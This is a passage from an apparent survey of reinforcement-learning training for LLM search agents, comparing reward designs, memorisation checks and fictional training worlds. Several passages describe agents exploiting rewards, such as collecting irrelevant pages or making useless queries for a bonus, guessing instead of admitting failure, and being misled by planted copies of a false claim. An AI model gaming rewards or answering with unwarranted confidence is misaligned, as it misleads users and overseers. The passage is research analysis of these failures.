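Even these closed-book scores may reflect guessing rather than memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in 2025 and can't have learned what happened in 2026, but it scored 6.3% in English and 10.3% in Chinese without tools. Those correct answers were presumably guesses, or answers that older knowledge made likely. Wang and colleagues used the same model to write the questions, which may have made its guesses unusually good. If other models guess about as well, most of Claude Opus 4.8's closed-book score could also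 come from guessing.

An agent with search can score low on a fresh test for reasons unrelated to memory. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 40 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of English questions at its highest reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also discarded questions that all six screening models could answer with search, so the test is hard partly by design. People solved 22% of the questions within two hours.

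Tests built on recent information soon go out of date. Wang and colleagues plan to update their test each year, removing questions that most of the leading models can answer closed-book. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) similarly draws new questions from recent news. LiveBrowseComp's 90-day window was recent in May 2026, but a model trained later that year could have read about the same events. Users of such tests need to repeat the closed-book check for each new model.

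How much of a test can be answered from memory also depends on the model. Rousseau and colleagues considered the documents in BrowseComp-Plus too recent for current models to know, and the systems they tested scored close to zero without search in almost every case. The larger models in the LiveBrowseComp study scored 19.7% to 44.5% on the same kind of questions, though they had four attempts and had to guess.

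### Changing what the agent reads

Researchers can also give an agent false documents, as Rousseau and colleagues did, instead of waiting for new facts. A correct answer then almost certainly came from memory or a guess. Agents gave so many correct answers on HotpotQA that Rousseau and colleagues recommend never using it to test search agents without a closed-book comparison. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the agent may not have known the right one or may have followed the documents over its correct memory. Asking the same question closed-book helps separate these cases. Some researchers invent the facts in the questions, so that no model can have learned them.

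*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests whether good evidence corrects a misleading memory, the reverse of the usual test with misleading evidence. The researchers collect a wrong answer that the model gave closed-book, then put it back into the conversation before the agent searches, either as a tentative guess or as a confident statement. For the Curious question, the model would start with its own earlier claim that the singer came from Houston. If it repeats the claim after reading Spears's biography, it relied too much on memory. If it never finds the biography, its queries may be at fault. In some runs, the researchers supply the evidence directly, which helps tell these two failures apart.

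Researchers can test whether a document mattered by comparing what the agent does with and without it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) makes this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, minimizing randomness in the agent's writing. It found that a document's apparent usefulness for a question doesn't predict how much it affects a search with several steps. For example, if the answer is McComb, Britney Spears's birthplace, a page that never mentions the town may still lead the agent to Spears. A biography that states her birthplace may change nothing if the agent would have answered correctly without it.

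## Can a different reward teach a model when to search?

A different reward can, to some extent, teach a model when to search. With rewards that depend on whether a search was needed, researchers have cut the number of searches by a third to two thirds, usually losing one or two points of accuracy. Rewards for finding useful text can raise accuracy, but plain outcome rewards often do about as well. In all the experiments below, the agents searched local copies of Wikipedia in both training and testing, so it is unknown whether any of these rewards would help with live search.

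### Paying the agent for finding the answer

DeSA, the training method that Wang and colleagues proposed after their analysis of faulty rollouts, begins with a reward for retrieval alone:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved text contains a reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a second stage, the reward switches to exact match. Wang and colleagues also tried a single stage with a combined reward, half for retrieval and half for the answer. The table shows the value of each reward for some possible rollouts on the Curious question.

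| Rollout | First stage | Second stage | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from memory | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds the biography, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the biography, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Useless search, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained only with outcome rewards with one trained by DeSA. All figures are percentages.

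| Measure | Outcome reward only | DeSA, after first stage | DeSA, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a fault | 23.36 | 14.60 | 6.96 |
| Search recall | 59.5 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Exact match | 36.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

Faults fell by half during the second stage, when the model was trained with an ordinary outcome reward. This fits the incentive argument, since an outcome reward favours searching once the model is good at it.

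The gain in accuracy is less certain. In the paper's main results, DeSA averaged 36.3% on the seven usual tests, and outcome rewards averaged 33.6%. Leaving out Bamboogle, one of the seven, cuts DeSA's lead from 2.7 points to 1.3. Lin and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards and the same retriever, and it scored 38.1% on the same tests. The two outcome-reward scores therefore differ by 4.5 points, which is more than DeSA's lead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DeSA's gain was 2.2 points, and none of it came from Bamboogle.

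Training with the combined reward gave a score of 35.0%, about halfway between the scores for outcome rewards and DeSA. Wang and colleagues think mixing the two goals confuses training. One possible reason is that the combined reward is the same for answering correctly from memory as for finding the biography and then answering wrongly. But the difference is only 1.3 points, based on one run of each method.

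They also tried rewarding the agent for the share of retrieved documents that contain the answer. This did slightly better on TriviaQA and PopQA but worse on all four multi-hop tests. A page that links Curious to Britney Spears might not mention McComb, so it might not count toward the reward even though the agent needs it.

The retrieval reward also stops being useful if training continues too long. After about 50 steps of the first stage, exact match dropped abruptly while recall kept rising. The model had learned to collect text containing the answer but had become worse at answering. When the researchers started the second stage from a later point in the first, the model took much longer to recover.

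### Charging for every search

DeSA doesn't discourage needless searches. The simplest way to do that is to subtract a little for each one. Lin and colleagues tested this as a comparison for their own method, using the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda N & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of searches and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 1.64 searches per question to 0.77, but its exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. On a set of questions that no model could answer from memory, it searched only 43.3% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the model trained with outcome rewards.

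A penalty of 0.05 seems too small to do this much damage. If an agent is right with probability $s$ when it searches and $m$ when it doesn't, searching has the higher expected reward only if

$$s(1 - \lambda N) > m$$

Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time after two searches and 55% of the time from memory. With the search penalty, the expected rewards are 0.54 and 0.55, so the reward favours answering from memory even though it is less accurate.

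GRPO can also magnify the search penalty, as it does small differences in format. Suppose all five rollouts on a question are right, four with one search and one with two. The rewards are 0.95 four times and 0.90 once, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −2. GRPO penalizes the rollout with the extra search as heavily as if it had been the only wrong answer. Making $\lambda$ smaller doesn't help here, because it cancels out. Consistent with this, when Lin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ fivefold, to 0.25, searches fell only from 0.77 to 0.67 per question.

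Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty. The number of searches fell sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250.

A bonus for searching can instead reward useless queries. In another of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the model earned an extra 0.5 for searching on questions it usually couldn't answer from memory before training, and for not searching on the others. A single meaningless query followed by a wrong answer could therefore earn half as much as a right answer does under an outcome reward. IKEA, an earlier method, gives a larger reward for right answers with fewer searches and 0.05 for a wrong answer after at least one search. This smaller bonus gives the model less incentive to make useless queries, but they can still earn it.

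### Training the decision separately

Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaSearch, uses neither a penalty nor a bonus. In its first stage, the model practises each question under two prompts, one that tells it to answer from memory and one that lets it search. GRPO compares the ten rollouts from the memory prompt only with each other, and the five from the search prompt only with each other. The model can therefore improve at searching even while its answers from memory are more accurate.

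In the second stage, the model learns to choose between the prompts. It first attempts each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers contain a reference answer, the program labels the question as answerable from memory. The model then reasons about whether it knows enough, outputs yes or no, and receives a reward of 1 if this matches the label. When a user asks a question, the model first makes this decision, then continues with the corresponding prompt.

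The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Right to skip" is the share of answers given without a search that were correct. As before, a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

| Training | Exact match (%) | Searches per question | Right to skip (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 38.1 | 1.64 | – | 50.0 |
| Penalty per search | 33.2 | 0.77 | 36.1 | 69.7 |
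| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1 | 1.00 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 0.88 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 1.08 | 45.1 | 76.3 |

AdaSearch made the best decisions about when to search, but when it skipped the search, it was still wrong more often than right. Searching wouldn't have fixed all of those wrong answers. Even so, the model is clearly overconfident, and AdaSearch restores some of the answering from memory that outcome rewards had removed. Raising the labelling threshold from 50% to 90% made the model more cautious. It then searched 1.21 times per question and scored 36.8%.

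AdaSearch's lead over IKEA in exact match is also doubtful. When Lin and colleagues sampled answers three times instead of always taking the most likely words, AdaSearch averaged 35.2% and IKEA 35.0%, though the difference in decision quality remained.

The method has the agent choose only once per question whether to search. An agent that remembers Britney Spears but not her birthplace has to choose the search prompt, and nothing then discourages it from looking up Spears as well. Lin and colleagues got similar results with a keyword retriever, but they didn't test live search.

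### Stopping at the first right answer

*AutoSearch* tries to teach a model when to stop. During training, the model gives a provisional answer after every search, and the program finds the first search, $t_c$, after which this answer is right. Leaving out some details about the last step, search number $t$ then earns

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.4/t_c - 0.05 & \text{if } t \le t_c \\ -0.1 & \text{if } t > t_c \\ 0.025 & \text{if no provisional answer is right} \end{cases}$$

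A rollout on the Curious question might include three searches. The first identifies the singer as Spears, and the model guesses "Kentwood, Louisiana". The second finds her biography, and the provisional answer changes to "McComb, Mississippi". The third looks up McComb's location. Since $t_c$ is 2, the first two searches add 0.15 each and the third subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.20. Stopping after the second search would have earned 0.30.

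The model also earns 1 for a right final answer, 0.1 for its format, and up to 1 in total for improvements in the F1 score of its provisional answers. Altogether, the rollout with three searches earns 2.30 and the one with two earns 2.40. But a right answer without searching earns only 1.10, because there are no provisional answers to reward. *AutoSearch* therefore gives a model no reason to skip a needless first search. The trained 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.03 to 1.07 searches on the three single-hop tests, so it probably searched on nearly every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

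This agent averaged 44.3% exact match on six tests, compared with 32.9% for the paper's reproduction of Search-R1. That baseline seems weak, since Lin and colleagues' version averaged about 41.8% on the same tests. The results are more convincing at 7 billion parameters, where the *AutoSearch* agent scored 48.0% with 1.27 searches per question and the baseline scored 46.8% with 2.36.

Most of the reduction in searches comes from the reward for stopping early. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter agent made 3.28 searches per question instead of 1.36 and scored a point lower. It averaged more than three searches even on single-hop questions. The remaining rewards encouraged better provisional answers, with almost no penalty for further searches.

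The method can also count a lucky guess as sufficient evidence. If the first search returns nothing useful but the model guesses "McComb, Mississippi", $t_c$ is 1. Training then penalizes the second search, which would have confirmed the guess. As with DeSA, all training and testing used a local retriever.

### Penalizing only the searches a model didn't need

SAAS, Tang and colleagues' method, penalizes a needless first search and redundant later ones. The model attempts each question eight times, four with the search tool disabled and four with it enabled. If at least two attempts without the tool are right, the question counts as needing no search. If none of those is right but at least one attempt with the tool is, the question counts as needing a search. In all other cases, SAAS applies no penalty.

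For a fully correct answer, the penalty is

$$\begin{cases} 0.05\,N & \text{if the question needs no search} \\ 0.05\,\max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{if it needs one} \end{cases}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt with the tool enabled. If one rollout answers the Curious question correctly after two searches and another after three, only the second loses 0.05.

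The penalties begin only after training with outcome rewards stops improving the model. This delay seems important, because a 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% with it and 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start. The model scored 42.8% when the questions were labelled only once, before training, probably because the labels went out of date as its recall improved.

The table shows the change from outcome rewards to SAAS. A language model judged the answers.

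| Model | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 → 45.8 | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100 → 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 → 48.7 | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100 → 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 → 52.8 | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100 → 47.5 |

The averages understate the loss of accuracy on the questions that most need searching. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2Wiki and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but almost nothing on the single-hop tests. On MuSiQue, it went from 3.63 searches per question to 1.30. Tang and colleagues describe the overall result as reducing over-search while maintaining accuracy, but the multi-hop results look like under-search, which they don't measure.

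Random errors in the labels may be partly responsible. If a model can answer a question from memory 30% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting at least two of four attempts right, and the question would then be labeled as needing no search even though the model usually gets it wrong. SAAS searched only a local copy of Wikipedia, so it is unclear how well its labels would work with a better search engine.

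### Comparisons under the same conditions

Papers that propose a new reward usually compare it with their own version of an older one, and these versions can differ by several points. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained agents under matched conditions with an outcome reward and with three methods that give credit to individual steps:

- **GiGPO** compares the actions that different rollouts took from similar points.
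- **Tree-GRPO** splits a rollout into branches and compares how they turn out.
- **IGPO** pays for a search according to how much it raises the model's probability of giving the right answer.

The outcome reward had the highest average exact match in three of five combinations of model and prompt format. In the other two, it was 3.0 and 1.7 points behind the best method. IGPO, whose reward is designed to encourage useful searches, had the most varied results. With Qwen3-8B, it came within half a point of the outcome reward in one format, but with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B it scored 29.7%, against 45.5% for the outcome reward. The base model trained this way averaged 1.00 searches per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model's probabilities are too noisy to show reliably whether a search helped.

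To see what the agents had learned, the researchers replayed each agent's rollouts and had the untrained model write its own query at each step. The GiGPO agent's queries found 49.6% of the supporting documents, against 40.0% for the untrained model's, but it made the fewest searches. The IGPO agent made the most, and 40% of what it retrieved overlapped with earlier results. The queries of the agent trained with the outcome reward found slightly less than the untrained model's, but that agent repeated itself least. Each form of step-by-step credit seems to have improved one habit and worsened another.

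The choice of documents mattered more than the choice of reward. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent trained with outcome rewards still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 831 of them, every rollout was correct, so GRPO had no difference in reward to train on. The other 866 had both correct and incorrect rollouts, so GRPO trained the agent to favor the correct ones, even though the expected evidence was missing. Some of these answers may have come from other pages that mention the same fact, but many were probably remembered or guessed.

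When the researchers added the missing documents, agents trained by all four methods scored 2 to 6 points higher. When they instead removed the affected questions from training, the difference between the two collections almost disappeared. DeSA, AdaSearch, *AutoSearch* and SAAS all used the 2018 copy and trained partly on HotpotQA, one of the datasets with missing documents. The collection may therefore have caused some of the reliance on memory that they try to correct.

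Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, got better results from retrieval rewards by using more detailed information about the evidence. They generated 14,000 questions and recorded which passages support each step. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, so an agent must identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. In one rollout, a search found evidence for the first and third steps but not the second. A simple coverage reward gives 2/3 for this, while a stricter version gives 1/3 because it doesn't count the dynasty until the agent has also found the evidence linking the king to his father.

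The researchers either added this credit to the reward for the whole rollout or gave it only to the query that found the evidence. The table shows average F1 over seven tests for Qwen3-4B, which scored 51.25 with outcome rewards alone.

| Evidence that earns credit | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Any supporting evidence | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Only if earlier steps are also covered | 52.82 | 52.96 |

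The best version gained 3.1 points overall and 4.8 on multi-hop questions. It found more of the evidence, but it was no better at answering when given the same amount of evidence. The stricter rule helped less when the credit went to the query, and that version scored a point below outcome rewards on PopQA, even though the rule seems more logical. Crediting the whole rollout also made almost no difference on TriviaQA. With about 3,200 test questions and apparently one run of each version, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

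When all five rollouts on a question are wrong, an outcome reward can't help, but credit for evidence can, because a rollout that finds part of the evidence can still earn more than the others. Repeating a search earns nothing extra, because Huang and colleagues count only new evidence. But if no rollout searches, all five earn zero retrieval credit. An agent that has stopped searching would need something else to make it start again.

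### Retrieval rewards with invented or live results

Retrieval rewards are also hard to combine with simulated search. In self-search, DeSA's first stage would reward the model for writing the right answer into its own invented results, which requires the same memorized knowledge as answering directly. The model could even list several candidate answers to improve its chances. Sun and colleagues' simulated engine has the correct answer in its prompt, so even a vague query could earn the reward.

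The live web causes a milder version of this problem. A check for matching text doesn't show whether a page supports the answer or just happens to contain it, and long web pages contain many names and dates. The check is nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, because almost any page contains the word "no". An agent could therefore earn more reward by opening more pages, even irrelevant ones. Huang and colleagues' coverage reward avoids this by requiring specific passages, but someone would have to identify suitable passages on a web that keeps changing. Live experiments would also be expensive. Zhao and colleagues, who made about 100 training runs, say they used only local documents because of the price of web search.

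## Does training on invented facts stop models from relying on memory?

Training on invented facts makes memory useless during training, and for some models the effect carries over to later tests. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained four models in a fictional world. Afterwards, two Qwen models did as well on questions about invented people and places as on matching questions about real ones, but the other two still did better with real names. Agents trained on invented facts can also do well on the live web, but the invented facts may not be the reason, because fictional training sets also tend to have cleaner answers and longer questions than the usual ones.

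### Taking away the shortcut

If the perfume, the singer and her birthplace in the Curious question all had made-up names, each with a made-up encyclopaedia page, no model could recall the answer, because it would appear nowhere in the text that models learn from. In the earlier formula for the push towards searching, the success rate from memory would fall to about zero, so searching would have the advantage if it ever succeeded.

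Training on invented facts works only if some rollouts search. If none do, they all fail, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Invented facts can keep a model from drifting back to memory, but they can't get it to search again once it has stopped altogether. A model can still guess, for example by answering "English" when a question asks for a country's language.

Models can score much higher when a test uses real names. *MemGym* (2026), which tests whether agents retain what they read, found that models scored 0.70 to 0.85 on an early version without retaining anything. The average fell to 0.113 in a revised version that replaced real names and numbers with invented ones, though that version also fixed some other faults.

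### How SearchGym builds a world

SearchGym (Zhang et al., ACL, July 2026) starts from a list of entity types and the relations allowed between them. For instance, a person has at most one spouse, and a city lies in one country. A program fills this structure with about 3,600 fictional entities, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a web page for each from its assigned facts. Generating the pages and questions cost $50.

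They then check that a search can find each link between two pages. For a link from a singer to her home town, for example, the program runs 15 queries and keeps the link only if at least five of them return the town's page. This removes most questions that an agent would fail because of the search engine.

The remaining links form chains, which are turned into about 41,000 questions of up to 12 hops. Most questions follow a single chain. Others compare the ends of two chains, such as the ages of two people, or use the answer to one chain as the start of another. Training begins with single chains of up to six hops and adds the harder kinds later.

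The agent searches and opens pages through separate actions. A search returns page summaries and addresses. Each summary contains only some of the page's facts, so the agent often has to open the page. The reward is the F1 score of the final answer.

### Results on the live web

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch using Google. The table compares the agents with the local and web versions of ASearcher. Scores are pass@4 percentages, and the last two columns are averages per question.

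| Agent | GAIA | xbench | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher 7B, trained locally | 26.2 | 43.0 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher 7B, trained on the web | 38.8 | 32.0 | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| SearchGym, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 49.0 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| SearchGym, Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 56.0 | 5.1 | 1.81 |

On GAIA's 103 text questions, the 7-billion-parameter SearchGym agent beats web-trained ASearcher by only four questions. Across GAIA and xbench, assuming xbench has 100 questions, the SearchGym agent answered 93 correctly and ASearcher 72. That difference is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that cheap simulated training can match training on the live web. The SearchGym agent also made fewer searches.

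But after the fictional training, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent for another 200 steps on real questions with a local copy of Wikipedia, to get it used to real documents. They call this phase minimal, but retrained versions of Search-R1 typically reached their best scores within 50 to 200 steps on real questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores without this phase, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the fictional training.

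The starting model also made a large difference. On the seven usual tests, the agent trained from the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 58.6%, while the one trained from the instruction-tuned version averaged 46.5%. That was lower than the 49.5% averaged by the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned agent. A single comparison between two agents is therefore weak evidence about the effect of their training data.

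Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | GAIA | xbench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| Full pages returned automatically | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| All question types mixed from the start | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| No second stage with harder questions | 28.2 | 37.0 |

The harder questions seem to have mattered most. In another experiment, raising the maximum length from 6 to 12 hops also improved scores on these two tests. Choosing which pages to open may have helped too, although the difference on GAIA was only seven questions. None of these experiments replaced the invented facts with real ones, so they can't show whether using invented facts helped.

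### A test that memory can't pass

Zhang and colleagues set aside 642 of their fictional questions for testing. Web-trained ASearcher correctly answered 24.5% of the single-chain questions and 7.2% of the more complex ones. The SearchGym agent of the same size answered 71.6% and 41.1%, close to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 69.4% and 47.6%.

ASearcher's low score could come from relying on memory or from not opening pages. In one printed example, which requires going from a person to a city, then to a country and its language, ASearcher and Kimi K2 stopped early and guessed. But ASearcher also hardly ever opened pages on the live web, and an agent with that habit would do badly in a world where the summaries leave facts out, even if it didn't rely on memory.

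The test is also easier for agents trained in SearchGym because, although the questions are new to them, they used the same pages and search engine for up to five passes of training. They may have memorised some of the invented facts. A closed-book test of the trained agents would have shown whether they had, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

### Clean data or invented data?

Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation for their results, which is that real training sets corrupt the reward. They had a language model check the NQ and HotpotQA questions used to train Search-R1, and it flagged 20.64% as faulty:

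| Fault | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 12.75 |
| The question is unclear | 4.71 |
| The answer is wrong | 2.82 |
| The question mixes languages | 0.36 |

For a question about the Indian economy's rank by GDP, the answer key has "seventh", but the current answer is "fourth", according to the audit. For a question about the monkey's name in *The Lion King*, the key has "Kwaheri" instead of "Rafiki". An agent that answers either question correctly gets no credit for it.

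An outdated answer key can still teach an agent to search. If the old copy of Wikipedia agrees with the key, the agent has to rely on what it reads, because recalling a newer fact would lose the reward. The damage comes when the key and the collection disagree or the collection lacks the evidence. The audit covered only the questions and answers, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Zhao and colleagues' finding that over a third of their training questions lacked supporting documents is better evidence of the problem.

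Zhang and colleagues also offer the audit as an explanation for why training collapses. Search-R1's public training logs show its reward collapsing after about 160 steps, while SearchGym's first stage improved steadily. They attribute the difference to data quality, but the two runs also differed in rewards and other settings.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, give a different explanation. A rollout that ends in a wrong answer often begins with a good query. In one of their runs, the first search in about 60% of wrong rollouts at step 140 found the same documents as a correct rollout. GRPO penalizes every token in a wrong rollout, so it can make the good query less likely even in correct rollouts. As the model becomes less sure of what it writes, these penalties have a larger effect, and eventually the model produces nonsense.

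Deng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that discourages updates that make successful actions less likely. They kept the same real questions and 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training had collapsed within 300 steps for all four models they tried, but it stayed stable with the new term. Average exact match for the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 35.0% at the best point before collapse to 48.0%. Faulty data is therefore not enough to make training collapse, although it could make a collapse more likely.

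The same approach helped a 3-billion-parameter base model that had settled on one search per question. Deng and colleagues protected the final answer less strongly than the reasoning and queries, to discourage early answers. The model's score rose from 36.0% to 44.0%, which they credit to further searches and reasoning. So training can correct at least some of the one-search habit without invented facts.

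Zhao and colleagues found that cleaning real data by adding the missing documents also helps by itself. SearchGym combines clean answers, guaranteed evidence, long questions and invented facts, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributes.

### Real and fictional questions under the same training

Kabra and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained one copy of each model on about 55,000 fictional questions and another on 55,000 real ones from NQ and HotpotQA. Both copies used the same algorithm, retriever and number of results per search. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

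Their fictional world is much simpler than SearchGym's. It has 1,000 people in 100 family trees, and a program writes a short article about each person by filling in a template. A typical question asks for the sister of the friend of someone's parent, and questions can take up to seven hops. A logic program works out every answer without a language model, so the answers are correct by construction.

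The table shows F1 scores from one of the two training runs for each Qwen2.5 model. SynthWorlds has two versions of the same questions, one with real names and one with invented names. FRAMES has real questions that need 2 to 15 hops.

| Test | 3B, fictional training | 3B, real training | 7B, fictional training | 7B, real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2Wiki | 56.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
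| MuSiQue | 41.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 34.8 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.1 on HotpotQA and 12.6 on FRAMES, so it learned a good deal about real search from made-up family trees. Kabra and colleagues conclude that training on real facts works better for older tests, which use the same 2018 Wikipedia facts, and that training on invented facts works better for newer tests with the Qwen models.

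The second conclusion depends on only two of the three newer tests, because training on real facts did slightly better on SynthWorlds with real names. Fictional training had its largest lead on the version with invented names, which resembles its own training. That leaves FRAMES as the only newer test about real facts where fictional training won. The two training sets had the same number of questions but differed in difficulty, so the lead on FRAMES may come from practice with questions that need more hops. NQ questions usually need one hop and HotpotQA questions two.

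Scores also varied between training runs. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on fictional questions averaged 44.7 on MuSiQue over two runs. One run scored 47.1, so the other must have scored about 42.3. Differences of 2 or 3 points in the table are therefore weak evidence. A few runs, mostly on real data, also broke down about halfway through, and Kabra and colleagues used an earlier version of the model for those. One of the failed runs used fictional data, so clean answers don't guarantee stable training.

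SynthWorlds gives the most direct evidence on whether models use memory less after training on invented facts. If a model does better with real names than with invented ones, its knowledge of the real world is probably helping. The next table shows F1 scores before and after this training, with the results after training averaged over both runs.

| Model | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
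| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

The gap disappeared for both Qwen models but barely changed for the other two. With real training questions, the gap grew to about 11 points for the smaller Qwen model. Every model had instructions to use only the search results and not its prior knowledge, but these evidently didn't remove the advantage of familiar names.

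The Qwen models' closed-book scores on PopQA changed by less than half a point, so training on fictional facts seems to have changed how they answered with a search tool but not what they could recall. They also learned to search more on harder questions, roughly in proportion to the number of hops. Llama's searches levelled off on the longest questions, and Phi's didn't increase with difficulty.

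The models hadn't just memorised the fictional world. When Kabra and colleagues tested them in a new world of the same size with none of the same facts, scores stayed about the same. Scores fell slightly in a world ten times larger. The researchers didn't test the agents on the open web, and most of their real-world tests used small collections made from each test's own evidence and distracting passages.

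An agent trained in an invented world can also learn shortcuts that don't work outside it. In one version, Kabra and colleagues added clues such as a person's hobby or date of birth. A rare clue often let the agent find the right page by pasting the whole question into the search tool, so it didn't need to break the question up.

The habit persisted in tests on real questions. One question was what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with the extra clues searched for the question word for word, tried five similar queries and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", one of the performer Julian Lennon's own songs. An agent trained without the clues first looked up the performer, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and found "Hey Jude".

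### What a fully solvable world leaves out

Every question in these worlds has an answer that the agent can find. A guess might earn a reward and giving up never does, so the agent has no incentive to admit that it found nothing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured the effect of this incentive using real questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answerable questions with an exact-match reward, then removed the evidence for some test questions. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs. Training on fictional questions would probably have the same effect if all of them were answerable.

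The agents also get no practice at doubting a source. SearchGym's pages come from one consistent set of facts, so they shouldn't contradict each other, but on the web many pages may copy the same mistake. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to Wikipedia and left the correct evidence in place. Five untrained models and seven trained search agents changed 58% to 73% of their previously correct answers to the false one. The copies filled the top search results, and agents often stopped before they reached the original source. Yang and colleagues examined three agents in the runs that did reach it, and these agents followed the false claim only 25% to 34% of the time.

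Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that the effect of adding unanswerable questions to training was hard to control. When these questions made up 30% of the training set, a model trained from scratch declined to answer 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had first learned to imitate a stronger agent declined only 1.8%. They got better results when the reward for declining depended on how often the model could already answer each question. Of the questions it chose to answer, the share it got right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

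Developers can also change real documents instead of inventing a world. Yang and colleagues trained an agent on versions of Wikipedia in which they rewrote the key passage to give a different answer, deleted it, or surrounded it with copies of a true or false claim. For the Curious question, a rewritten biography might give Spears's birthplace as Houston, and an agent that answered McComb from memory would lose reward. When there were eight copies of a false claim, their agent followed it in 28.9% of cases, compared with 67.7% for an agent trained on the same questions with exact match. Their agent declined to answer 37.6% of the time when the evidence was missing, but also 27.8% of the time when it was present, so it was still poor at telling the two cases apart.

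Developers can also use a simulator to make searching harder, as the Qwen team did by having its simulator leave complete answers out of its extracts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* names this control and the ability to simulate many environments as the two advantages of a simulator, and says that cutting costs isn't the purpose.

Fictional worlds also give a model no practice at deciding when to skip a search. Every question needs one, so answering directly never earns a reward, but real users may ask questions the model can already answer. SearchGym's agent made fewer searches than ASearcher on two difficult live tests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many were needless. Mixing in real questions that the model can answer from memory might help, though an ordinary outcome reward would still do little to discourage searching on them. Kabra and colleagues suggest blending fictional and real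 data as a next step but haven't tried it.
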